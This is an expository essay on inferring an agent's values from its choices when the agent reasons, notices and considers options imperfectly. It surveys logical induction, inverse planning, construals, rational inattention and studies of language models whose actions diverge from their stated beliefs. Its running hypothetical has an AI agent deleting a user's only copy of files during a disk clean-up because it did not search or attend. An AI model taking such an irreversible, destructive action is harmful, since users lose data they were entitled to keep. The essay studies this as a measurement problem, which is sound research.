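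To infer values with this theory, the observer must know what separates the rows and which one the agent was using. If the rows are too narrow, the table only lists what the agent does in each situation without explaining it, a worry that Elga and Rayo acknowledge. The observer must also assume that the agent has the same values in every row, though Elga and Rayo mention that a fuller theory would let values vary too. An agent might then weigh the loss at 100 when talking about the user's files and at 20 when cleaning a disk, and nothing it said in conversation would reveal the second number. It would help to tell the agent during the clean-up that the backups have stopped. If it accepts this and still mostly deletes, the reason can't be that it missed an inference about the backups.

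### Beliefs that improve with computation

The folder agent is one step away from its conclusion. Other conclusions take hours of calculation, and an agent needs some way to act in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including claims about unsolved mathematical problems and the outputs of long computations. The algorithm revises those probabilities over time.

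*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses an analogy with a stock market to describe the standard that the algorithm meets. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price of its share, so if the reasoner gives a statement 50% on some day, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

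*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction values bets using worlds that need only obey the rules for words such as "and" and "not". Statements that nobody can prove may therefore have a probability above zero, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation still add up to 1. A market that paid out only on proof would instead measure whether statements are provable.

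A logical inductor often learns a pattern long before it could check each case. When the answers look random, it learns to assign probabilities that match how often each answer occurs. For digits like the one in Lipman's example, it would give each possible value a probability of about one in ten, so the box's expected value would be about $180 until someone computed the digit.

Suppose that checking whether the backups still run means tracing thousands of lines of scripts. If the agent assigns probability b to the backups having stopped, deletion is worth 10 − 5b. After a little thought, b might be 0.2, so deletion is worth 9 and the agent deletes. After more thought, b might be 0.6, so deletion is worth 7 and the agent archives. Its choice changes even though it has read nothing new and its values are the same.

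The observer therefore needs to know how far the agent's reasoning had progressed when it chose. The observer can't get this from the theory, because a limit on total profits still allows any single price to be badly wrong for a long time. The observer could instead give the agent different amounts of time to think and compare its choices, assuming that thinking changes its probabilities but not its utilities. For a language model, the observer must also assume that its beliefs improve in a roughly similar way.

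### Two descriptions of one act

Revealed preference assumes that an observer can tell when an agent faces the same option twice. This assumption becomes a problem if the agent doesn't see what follows from a description. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use second finger from left" and "use fourth finger from right" both describe this act. If her probabilities needn't be coherent, she may value the two descriptions differently.

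Suppose the folder agent deletes when the options are "delete the folder" and "archive the folder", but archives when the first option is "delete the folder that the retired server used to back up". This can happen even if the agent weighs the loss at 100 both times, because the second description leads it to combine the two facts, which lowers the value of deletion from 10 to 5. An observer who treats the two deletions as one option will find that the agent has broken the weak axiom, and may wrongly conclude that its values changed.

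The observer has to decide which descriptions the agent itself recognises as the same act. If the observer counts the two descriptions as different options, the choices are consistent. But if every new wording is a new option, no choices can break the axiom, and the observer can't apply what the agent did under one wording to any other.

Lipman's theory covers reversals by people who don't see that two descriptions are equivalent. He notes that some writers also include reversals by people who know the descriptions are equivalent but still react differently, which would be harder to explain by a missed conclusion. To distinguish the two cases, an observer can tell the agent that both descriptions refer to the same act and then offer both choices again. If the reversal persists, the wording itself is affecting the choice. If it disappears, a missed inference is the more likely cause, although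 a model that sees both versions together may also match its choices to appear consistent.

### Inferring how much an agent computed

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the softmax rule ignores how hard it is to work out each option's value. They describe an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. The orange star is as valuable as before and the best route to it is no worse, so the softmax rule can't explain the change.

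Their method infers the agent's rewards R together with its budget β, the number of steps it computes before acting. The observer doesn't see the budget, so the predicted probability of an action averages over the possible ones:

P(a) = Σ_β p(β) × P(a | R, β)

This would normally require simulating the agent once for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid that by assuming the agent uses an anytime algorithm, which builds each step on the last and can stop after any step with a usable answer. One run to the largest budget then also produces the results for all the smaller ones.

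Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents that searched mazes with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves exactly, compared with 20% for the softmax rule. The noise levels inferred under the softmax rule didn't differ significantly between the agents, so they couldn't be used to tell which agents had searched further. The test favoured the method because the observer knew the form of the search and of the rule of thumb that the agents used to judge positions. The method still made some errors, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the inferred rewards. They then applied it to people describing colours to each other and to human chess games, where it did at least as well as the softmax rule and the inferred budgets correlated with skill and difficulty.

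The folder agent's deletions could reflect its budget in the same way. If it weighs the loss correctly but connects the two files in only 18% of runs, it deletes in 73% of runs, as often as the agent that weighs the loss at 20. To tell these explanations apart, an observer could spread the facts over more files. An agent that sometimes misses the connection would probably delete more often as the inference got longer, while an agent that always draws the conclusion but gives the loss too little weight would not.

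An observer of a language model doesn't know its algorithm, and the length of its written reasoning is a poor proxy for its budget. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, at many points while it reasoned about its next move in a simple grid, and forced it to choose. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. Much of a long passage of reasoning may therefore have no effect on the choice.

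### Language models that don't act on what they report

Several studies have compared what language models report with what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the market's odds and $100, and told it to bet according to its own estimate. For instance, a model with logarithmic utility that puts an event at 55.4% when the market's odds imply 45.4% should stake $18.30 on it.

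Each model bet on the side favoured by its reported probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been. Six of the seven had bet on the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so most understood the task. The models may have revised their probabilities after seeing the market's odds, which the first prompt didn't include. But a model that moves its probability part of the way towards the market's should still bet on the same side, but bet less.

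When Pal and colleagues changed the utility function from linear to logarithmic, the correlation between the directions of a model's bets was around 90%. The models were betting consistently, on some basis other than the probabilities they had reported.

A second experiment gave models 400 trivia questions and a search tool to use only if unsure. Pal and colleagues scored each model from −1 to +1 by whether it searched less as its confidence rose. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and some were close to zero. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and a consistent model would keep the answers it was surest of. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, so consistency doesn't depend simply on how capable a model is. Asking three smaller models to state their confidence after answering raised their scores by an average of 0.19 when the researchers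 measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, but by only 0.01 when they used the probabilities of single words.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The methods of asking may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief that it uses for both reporting and betting. Elga and Rayo's theory suggests a version of the second explanation, in which the model uses different rows of the table when it reports and when it bets.

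According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often give useful reports of their uncertainty, yet keep answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is high enough that they should abstain. An observer who took the reported confidence at face value would infer that the models care little about the penalty, but they may equally have failed to work out that their uncertainty meant they should abstain.

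Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report a more favourable result for newer and stronger models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked each model for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could link these outputs. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some outputs ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse.

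The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pal and colleagues' betting test requires a bet to match the reported probability, at least in direction. Smolin and Wilder's main test lets each kind of decision have its own threshold, so a model can count as coherent even if it always demands better odds than it should. But that freedom makes it hard for an observer to infer the model's values. An agent should archive the folder when q is above 2/L, which is 0.02 if L is 100. Suppose it archives only when the probability it reports is above 0.1. It may weigh the loss at 20, or it may weigh the loss at 100 and act on a reported 10% as if it were 2%. The 0.1 threshold predicts its behaviour equally well in both cases.

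Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch directly. Their belief-action gap is the expected value that an agent gives up, by its own beliefs and values, when it takes action a:

gap = max_b E[v(b)] − E[v(a)]

Here v(b) is how much the agent values the result of action b, and the average is over what it believes about its situation. An agent that acts on q = 0.05 and L = 100 has a gap of 8 − 5 = 3 if it deletes the folder. An agent that takes the backups for granted has no gap, because deleting is the best choice given the beliefs it is using. If the observer instead calculates the gap from what that agent says about the server in an interview, the gap is 3 again.

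In the grid experiment, gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues estimated its beliefs from its internal activations, and these estimates became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the way was blocked.

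The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from its moves, assuming that it knew where it was. The inferred values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If those values are wrong, a move that looks like a failure to act on a belief may have been the move the model preferred.

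## Inferring beliefs and attention from sequences of actions

Okcu and colleagues had to assume what the model believed about its position before they could infer its values. Inverse planning can infer beliefs and values together. The observer assumes a planner, works out how probable the observed actions would be under each combination of beliefs and values, and updates by Bayes' rule. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes this as inverting a generative model of rational action, meaning a model that produces actions from mental states. If θ stands for everything about the agent that the observer doesn't know:

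P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is how probable the observer thought θ was beforehand.

Suppose an observer considers the six folder agents in the first section equally likely, and then sees one deletion. The probability that the observed agent is the one that makes no error falls from 17% to 1%, and the probability that it is the one that never considered archiving rises to 23%. The probabilities for the agent that puts q at 0.01 and the agent that weighs the loss at 20 stay at 17%.

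A sequence of different actions can reveal more. Suppose the agent can first look for a second copy, which lowers its utility by 0.5, and then delete if it finds one and archive if it doesn't. If the agent looks, it had considered that there might be only one copy. But with α = 1, the agent that puts q at 0.01 looks first in 54% of runs and the agent that weighs the loss at 20 does so in 52%, so observing a search barely helps distinguish them.

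### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues built a planner that allows for both false beliefs and temptation. The observer infers the agent's beliefs, its utilities, how noisy its choices are, and how strongly it discounts the future. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of discounting. With k = 1 and d in days, an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. It prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

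The observer also infers whether the agent foresees these reversals. In one example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Alice takes that route and gives in to temptation. Beth knows that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café. Alice's mistake is partly an error of perception, because she misjudges what she will do near the shop.

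Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop, which gives the observer another explanation. If the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. This explanation requires both that she falsely believed the shop was open and that she strongly likes noodles. If she knew the shop was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

Evans and colleagues showed Beth's route to 40 people, without saying what she liked or knew, and asked them to explain it. People mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than avoiding temptation. The model's three highest-scoring explanations were also the three that people gave most often, but this was a weak test because there were only four categories, including "other".

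In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts on two trips and go to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. The human majority was within the margin of error of an even split, so it only weakly supports the model with temptation. Human judgements are also only a stand-in for the truth, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

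Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, put methods of this kind into a common framework. Their agent has one rule for turning observations into beliefs and another for turning beliefs into actions, and either can be faulty. The observer fixes some features of the agent in advance and infers the rest. They argue that many options lie between fixing nothing and assuming a perfect agent.

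### Planning on a construal

The agents in these examples can be wrong about a shop's opening hours, but they still plan with the whole map. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a construal, a mental picture that contains only some of the details. For example, someone moving a coffee table may picture the table but not the couch behind them, so they decide to pull the table and end up backing into the couch.

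In their theory, called value-guided construal, each detail is a cause and its effect, such as walking into the couch and being stopped by it. Write φᵢ(s′ | s, a) for the probability that detail i alone would give to the next state s′ after action a in state s. A construal c is a set of these details, and the agent plans as if the world worked like this:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′ | s, a), with the product over the details in c

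The best plan in this simplified world is π_c. The agent then carries out π_c in the real world, where the omitted details still have their effects. The value of representation is how well the plan really does, minus a cost for each detail:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here U(π_c) is the expected utility of the plan in the real world and |c| is the number of details. An ideal planner with limited attention picks the construal with the highest value.

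In the folder example, the detail is the possibility that this is the only copy. An agent that leaves it out plans to delete, which it expects to be worth 10 but is really worth 5. An agent that includes it plans to archive, which is worth 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the extra detail. The ideal planner therefore includes it. But if the true q were 0.01, the agent would delete either way, and deleting would be worth 9 without the detail and 8 with it. The ideal planner would then leave out a real hazard because considering it wouldn't change the plan.

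One difficulty is that an agent seems to need the full picture to know which details it can safely ignore. Ho and colleagues set aside how people find good construals and claim only that people's planning looks as if they had found them.

To test this, they had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should represent. A second set of mazes included obstacles that lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. In these mazes, the theory also predicted which obstacles people could recall. Removing the theory's predictions from a statistical model of people's answers worsened the fit more than removing any of ten alternatives, including measures of how eye-catching an obstacle was. This is good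 evidence that people simplify selectively, but it comes from their memories, and an observer who sees only their moves has less information.

### An observer who ignores construals

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when an observer assumes that an agent took everything in the environment into account when planning. Someone wants coffee from a bakery in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant, and the observer concludes that she prefers fast food.

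The remedy is to infer the reward R and the construed workings of the world, T̃, together from the path ζ that the agent took. Rane and colleagues call this the inverse construal problem:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Standard inverse reinforcement learning puts the true workings of the world, T, in place of T̃ and infers only R.

They compared the two methods on simulated walkers in mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some squares in the walls, called notches, were a lighter blue and let a walker through. The hardest case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but didn't know about notches. In one of three mazes, it could reach the pink goal without using a notch, and it did. In the other two, it went to the yellow goal. Because the walker chose yellow twice and pink once, the standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly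 inferred a preference for pink.

The joint method could do this because in one of the three mazes the walker could reach pink without a notch. A walker that preferred yellow would have had no reason to choose pink there. In the other two mazes, a walker that ignores notches ends up at yellow whichever goal it prefers, so no amount of data from those mazes alone would have revealed its preference.

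When 100 people watched replays of the same walks, 70% judged the preference correctly in the hardest case and at least 98% did in each of the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation once they are told about it, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves.

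Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The loss is the difference in performance, on the real task, between the policies learned with and without allowing for a construal:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay, and the last term is the largest gap between the real and construed probabilities of what happens next. At γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, so even a small gap allows a large loss. The formula gives only an upper bound on the loss, so the maze simulations were needed to show that real losses occur.

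### Recovering attention from driving

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turned the problem around. They assumed that the observer knows the reward and wants to infer what the agent tends to overlook. Their agents choose a construal C, now a set of objects, partly for its value and partly out of habit. A driver from North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while one from southern California may not. The probability of choosing C in state s is:

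P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(s, C))

In this formula φᵢ counts the objects of type i in the construal, such as ice patches. A positive λᵢ is a bias towards noticing them and a negative one is a bias towards ignoring them. The observer doesn't see which construal the agent chose, so the probability of its actions adds up all the possibilities:

P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) × Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

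The observer's estimate is the set of biases that makes this probability highest.

In the first test, a car on a grid gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. It loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 1 or 2 for each move. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car on ice slips sideways with a probability of 0.4 and may hit something. In one scene, the best drivers avoid both ice patches. A driver with λ = −10 for ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and a driver with λ = −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

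Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, each with biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Every agent made five trips through each of 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was much less accurate about parked cars.

The stakes explain the difference. Suppose an agent that leaves a parked car out of its construal will hit it and get −100 instead of 100. Including the car is then worth 199, after the penalty of 1. A bias of −50 lowers this to 149 and a bias of 50 raises it to 249, but the agent is practically certain to include the car either way, so agents with opposite biases drive the same way. If ignoring a cone reduces the reward by only 10, including it is worth 9, and the bias determines whether the agent does so. Ordinary behaviour may therefore reveal little about an agent's tendency to overlook the things that matter most,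 unless that tendency is strong enough to outweigh the stakes.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an observer could explain the same driving by an unusual reward, without modeling attention. They generated 100 trips by an agent with a bias of −10 about ice and 10 about cones, then applied inverse reinforcement learning. The method was given the true reward and could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the agent's noise and how much the agent discounted the future.

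Even the best fit was poor. The original agent used two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted agent used the first and mostly avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An agent that likes ice still knows that it may slip, so it plans differently from an agent that believes the ice is ordinary road.

This result is more hopeful than the tie between the two folder agents, because here overlooking a hazard and valuing it differently led to different behaviour. But Banerjee and colleagues chose a scene where the standard method fails, and they allowed only a few kinds of bonus. A separate reward for every move in every position could reproduce much more of the driving.

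Banerjee and colleagues' last experiment used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. A driving program trained in simulation controlled one car, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To find out how the program would drive on a given construal, they removed the vehicles outside that construal from its input, so they didn't have to train a new driver for each one. A developer could similarly delete the line about the retired server from a language model's prompt to see how the model acts without it.

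They simulated 215 agents with different biases about which vehicles to watch, such as those straight ahead or those on a collision course. The method recovered the biases reliably from 80 trips per agent, or about 12 minutes of driving. They had each agent notice only one other vehicle per trip to keep the calculation manageable. A scene with 15 other vehicles then has 15 construals, while allowing every combination would give 32,768.

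The same model of attention generated all the driving behaviour and guided the observer's interpretation of it, so the experiments show that the method works when its assumptions are true, not that people or language models satisfy them. Banerjee and colleagues call testing on human behaviour an important next step. They also point out that their agents keep one construal for a whole trip. This poorly describes an agent that starts to clean up a disk, reads a settings file halfway through and realises that the folder has no backup. The observer also had to list the possible biases in advance and know the reward, which is in doubt when an AI system deletes someone's files. Banerjee and colleagues left inferring reward and attention together to later work.

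### Inferring reward and attention together

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer both the reward people pursue and how far ahead they plan, which can vary by situation. Their data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. They train several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, then estimate which mixture of planners best fits people's choices in each situation.

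On trips it had not seen, the method predicted people's next action correctly 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. A program that copied people's actions without inferring a reward did better than both, at 69% and 79%. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods correlated with each other at about 0.75 and 0.86 in the two settings, not far below the correlations Kim and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same method. So allowing for limited foresight changed the predicted actions considerably but the inferred reward much less. Nobody measured how far ahead the participants were thinking, so the inferred depth could partly reflect something else. Limited foresight also differs from overlooking an object that is already in view.

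Another approach assumes that people choose how much to notice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a model in which the agent picks whatever attention gives it the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of gathering information. An observer can then infer both the reward and that cost from the same choices. This inference assumes that the agent's attention is optimal, an assumption that an agent with the habits Banerjee and colleagues describe would violate.

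Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why demonstrations may not be enough. A robot watches a person carry a coffee cup past a laptop, sometimes close to it and sometimes not. The person may not mind how close the cup gets, or may have been too busy keeping it upright to think about the laptop. In their model, the probability of a path τ is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

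Here φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop; θᵢ is how much the person values that feature; and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it. As with probability and utility, we can infer only the product of attention and value from the path. An agent that seems to give the loss of a folder a weight of 20 could have a weight of 100 and an attention of 0.2.

Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, say which one it is unsure about, and ask for new demonstrations. The robot then assumes that the person is attending to that feature and attributes any remaining indifference to their values. In simulations, this recovered the reward with fewer new demonstrations than asking about random features.

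They also tested it with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths. When it asked for more demonstrations without naming a feature, the reward got worse by 0.018. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature. The result shows that a reminder can correct inattention. But the experimenters had told everyone to care about all four goals, including keeping away from the laptop, so the study didn't test how well the method would recognise someone who really didn't care about one of them.

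## When what an agent notices depends on what it values

Merker and colleagues treat attention and value as two separate numbers. But the person who ignored the laptop may have done so because they didn't care what happened to it. In that case, an error of value caused the error of perception.

Suppose the folder agent can search for a second copy before it acts, at a cost of k, and the search always gives the right answer. The agent then deletes the folder if it finds a copy and archives it if it doesn't, so searching is worth:

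0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 − k = 9.9 − k

Without searching, an agent that weighs the loss at 100 would archive the folder, for an expected payoff of 8, so it searches if k is below 1.9. An agent that weighs the loss at 20 would delete the folder, for an expected payoff of 9, so it searches only if k is below 0.9. At k = 1, the first agent searches and the second deletes. The second agent really doesn't know whether another copy exists, because it cared too little about the loss to search.

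Giving such an agent the facts can make its values look sound, because it archives the folder once it learns that the folder is the only copy. Wang and colleagues warned agents about hazards that the agents may likewise have missed because they didn't care enough to look for them.

The highest k at which an agent still searches is better evidence of L. At q = 0.05, an agent with L below 40 searches if k is below 0.05 × (L − 2), so an agent that stops searching at k = 0.9 weighs the loss at 20. An agent with L above 40 would archive by default, and it stops searching at k = 1.9 however large L is.

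The effort of searching can't explain the deletion by itself, because an agent with the right values would archive the folder instead if searching were too much work. But if the archive drive is full, the agent has to leave the folder alone when it finds no copy, and searching is worth 9.5 − k, where k is the effort it takes. An agent that weighs the loss at 100 then deletes without searching at k = 5, and one that weighs it at 20 does the same at k = 1. An observer who doesn't know k can't tell which agent deleted the folder.

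### Testing whether inattention pays

Economists call this trade-off rational inattention. In the theory, which Christopher Sims pioneered, an agent chooses what to learn by comparing how much it expects the information to improve its decisions with what it must give up to get it. That may be money, time or mental effort, and the observer usually can't see how much.

A record of choices from different menus is not enough to test the theory. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, credits this point to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak. If someone sometimes picks a and sometimes b, they may have trouble perceiving how the two differ, or may want both almost equally. Block and Marschak called these causes perceptibility and desirability, and wanted to separate them to predict what people do when only one changes.

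Caplin recommends recording how often the agent takes each action in each state of the world, when the observer knows the state and the agent has to find it out. For the folder agent, a developer could prepare a thousand test folders, 50 of which hold the only copy of their contents, and record what the agent does with each kind.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives two conditions that such data meet if and only if some cost of information makes the agent's behaviour optimal. The paper assumes the observer also knows the utilities and the agent's initial probabilities.

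The first condition is called "no improving action switches". Write p(s | a) for the share of state s among the runs in which the agent took action a. For every other action b:

Σₛ p(s | a) × [u(b, s) − u(a, s)] ≤ 0

The agent must not be able to do better by switching to a different action every time it took a given one. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) applies this condition to an experiment in which people try to match one of two actions to one of two states. In that experiment, the condition requires only that people take each action in its matching state at least as often as in the other state. If the folder agent deletes all thousand folders, 5% of its deletions destroy an only copy, and the condition holds only if L is at most 40.

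The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares different decision problems. Exchanging what the agent learned in one problem for what it learned in another must not raise its total utility, before subtracting the cost of attention. Suppose the agent searches for copies in a batch of folders that holds valuable files (L = 100), but not in a batch that holds minor ones (L = 20).

| | Valuable files | Minor files | Total |
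|---|---|---|---|
| searches only for valuable files | 9.9 | 9 | 18.9 |
| searches only for minor files | 8 | 9.9 | 17.9 |

The agent passes, but one that searched only for copies of the minor files would fail. The same figures bound the cost of a search. The agent searched when doing so would raise 8 to 9.9, so a search costs at most 1.9. It declined to search when doing so would raise 9 to 9.9, so a search costs at least 0.9. Batches with other stakes could narrow this range.

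People seem to do reasonably well on such tests. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), Dean and Neligh found in 2023 that laboratory participants' choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning. Their test did not assume any particular formula for the cost of learning.

The theory allows for an agent that is ignorant, but it assumes that the agent starts with the right probabilities, knows which states are possible and draws the right conclusions from what it learns. An observer who applies the theory to the agent that puts q at 0.01 will again mistake an error in the agent's perception for an error in its values.

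### Tests on machine-learning systems

*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applied the two conditions to 200 networks that sort pictures into ten categories. The state is the true category, and the action is the label the network gives. The networks' utilities were unknown, so the paper tested whether any utilities and information costs would satisfy both conditions. The networks passed by a large margin, but many utility functions fit the same data, and a utility of zero for everything always passes.

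To get a single answer, they chose the utilities that were simplest in a certain mathematical sense. For one network design, the utility of labelling a truck correctly was 170.69 and that of labelling a ship correctly was 1.43, which they interpreted as giving trucks about 100 times the priority. Under a second training schedule, which differed only in how often it halved the size of the training steps, the utilities were 11.90 for trucks and 145.99 for ships. It is hard to believe that this small change reversed what the networks valued. The utilities still predicted the accuracy of networks trained on noisier pictures to within about 6 percentage points.

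Their main test also compared networks trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the data. They assumed that all the networks faced the same cost of information and differed only in their utilities. A network that mislabels pictures because it has had little training therefore appears to value correct labels less.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling machine learning*, instead changed the incentives by varying the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. The network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays (NOMIS Foundation, *Modeling machine learning*, 2022). On an intuitive view of machine learning, a network has a fixed capacity and learns whatever reduces the loss most. Learning would then take no effort up to that limit, so a folder agent able to search for copies of valuable files would also search for copies of minor ones, because 9.9 is better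 than 9.

The network's behaviour deviated systematically from this prediction, changing with the loss function much as a person's would if learning were costly. This is good evidence that what a system learns to see can depend on what its training rewards. But the abstract of the working paper *Modeling Machine Learning* calls the inferred cost a "pseudo-cost" because it may not correspond to any resources the network uses.

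In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) studied a language-model agent that sorts text into six levels of hate speech. They collected 200 pairs of true and chosen levels and computed the utilities that satisfied the conditions by the widest margin. Recognising the most toxic level had the highest utility. However, the sample is small, averaging fewer than six observations for each of the 36 possible pairs, and the result may simply reflect that extreme abuse is the easiest to recognise.

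Jain and Krishnamurthy partly motivate their approach by comparing rational inattention with self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights different parts of its input. The resemblance is weak support, because a model can weight its input without calculating whether looking is worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sensibly recommends using revealed-preference tests of language models to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

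### Options that an agent ignores because of its values

An agent's values can also affect which options it considers. Suppose a developer tests two groups of models that can only delete or archive, and every model considers deletion.

| | Weigh the loss at 100 | Weigh the loss at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| first group | 50% of models, consider archiving in 80% of runs | 50% of models, consider archiving in 20% of runs |
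| second group | 80% of models, consider archiving in 50% of runs | 20% of models, consider archiving in 50% of runs |

Apart from random slips, both groups archive in 40% of runs. If the developer makes archiving faster, so that it is worth more than 9, both archive in 50%. If archiving becomes so slow that it is worth less than 5, neither group archives. No change in the speed of archiving separates the groups, even though far more models in the second group have the right values. Listing archiving in the prompt could separate them, because at the original speed the first group would then archive in 50% of runs and the second in 80%.

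In the first group, a model's failure to think of archiving is evidence about its values. It raises the probability from 50% to 80% that the model weighs the loss at 20. In the second group, the same failure doesn't change that probability.

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) studies this dependence in households' choices of insurance deductibles, the amounts policyholders pay themselves after a loss. It uses price differences unrelated to households' preferences. These differences can identify both preferences and consideration if consideration depends on preferences in certain restricted ways, for example if it shifts proportionally towards safer options as people become more averse to risk. If each option's price varies separately, both can be identified even when preferences affect consideration in almost any way.

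Households indifferent to risk considered each of the safer options 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households, and 11% less often than households with median risk aversion. So people tended to overlook what they valued less. But the households were strongly risk-averse on average and still considered low coverage more often than high coverage, so a taste for risk can't explain most of what they overlooked.

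By contrast, *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) allows the options people consider to differ between two broad types of decision-maker, but assumes that within a type they don't depend on how risk-averse someone is. An observer who made a similar assumption about the first group of models would treat every failure to think of archiving as unrelated to how much weight a model puts on the loss.

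### Whether failing to notice is a moral failing

Iris Murdoch, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), argued that much of moral life lies in how people attend to things before they choose. Her example is a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is common and childish, but always treats her well. The woman suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch considers this moral progress even though the woman's outward behaviour never changes, and if she is right, some moral differences can't be inferred from choices.

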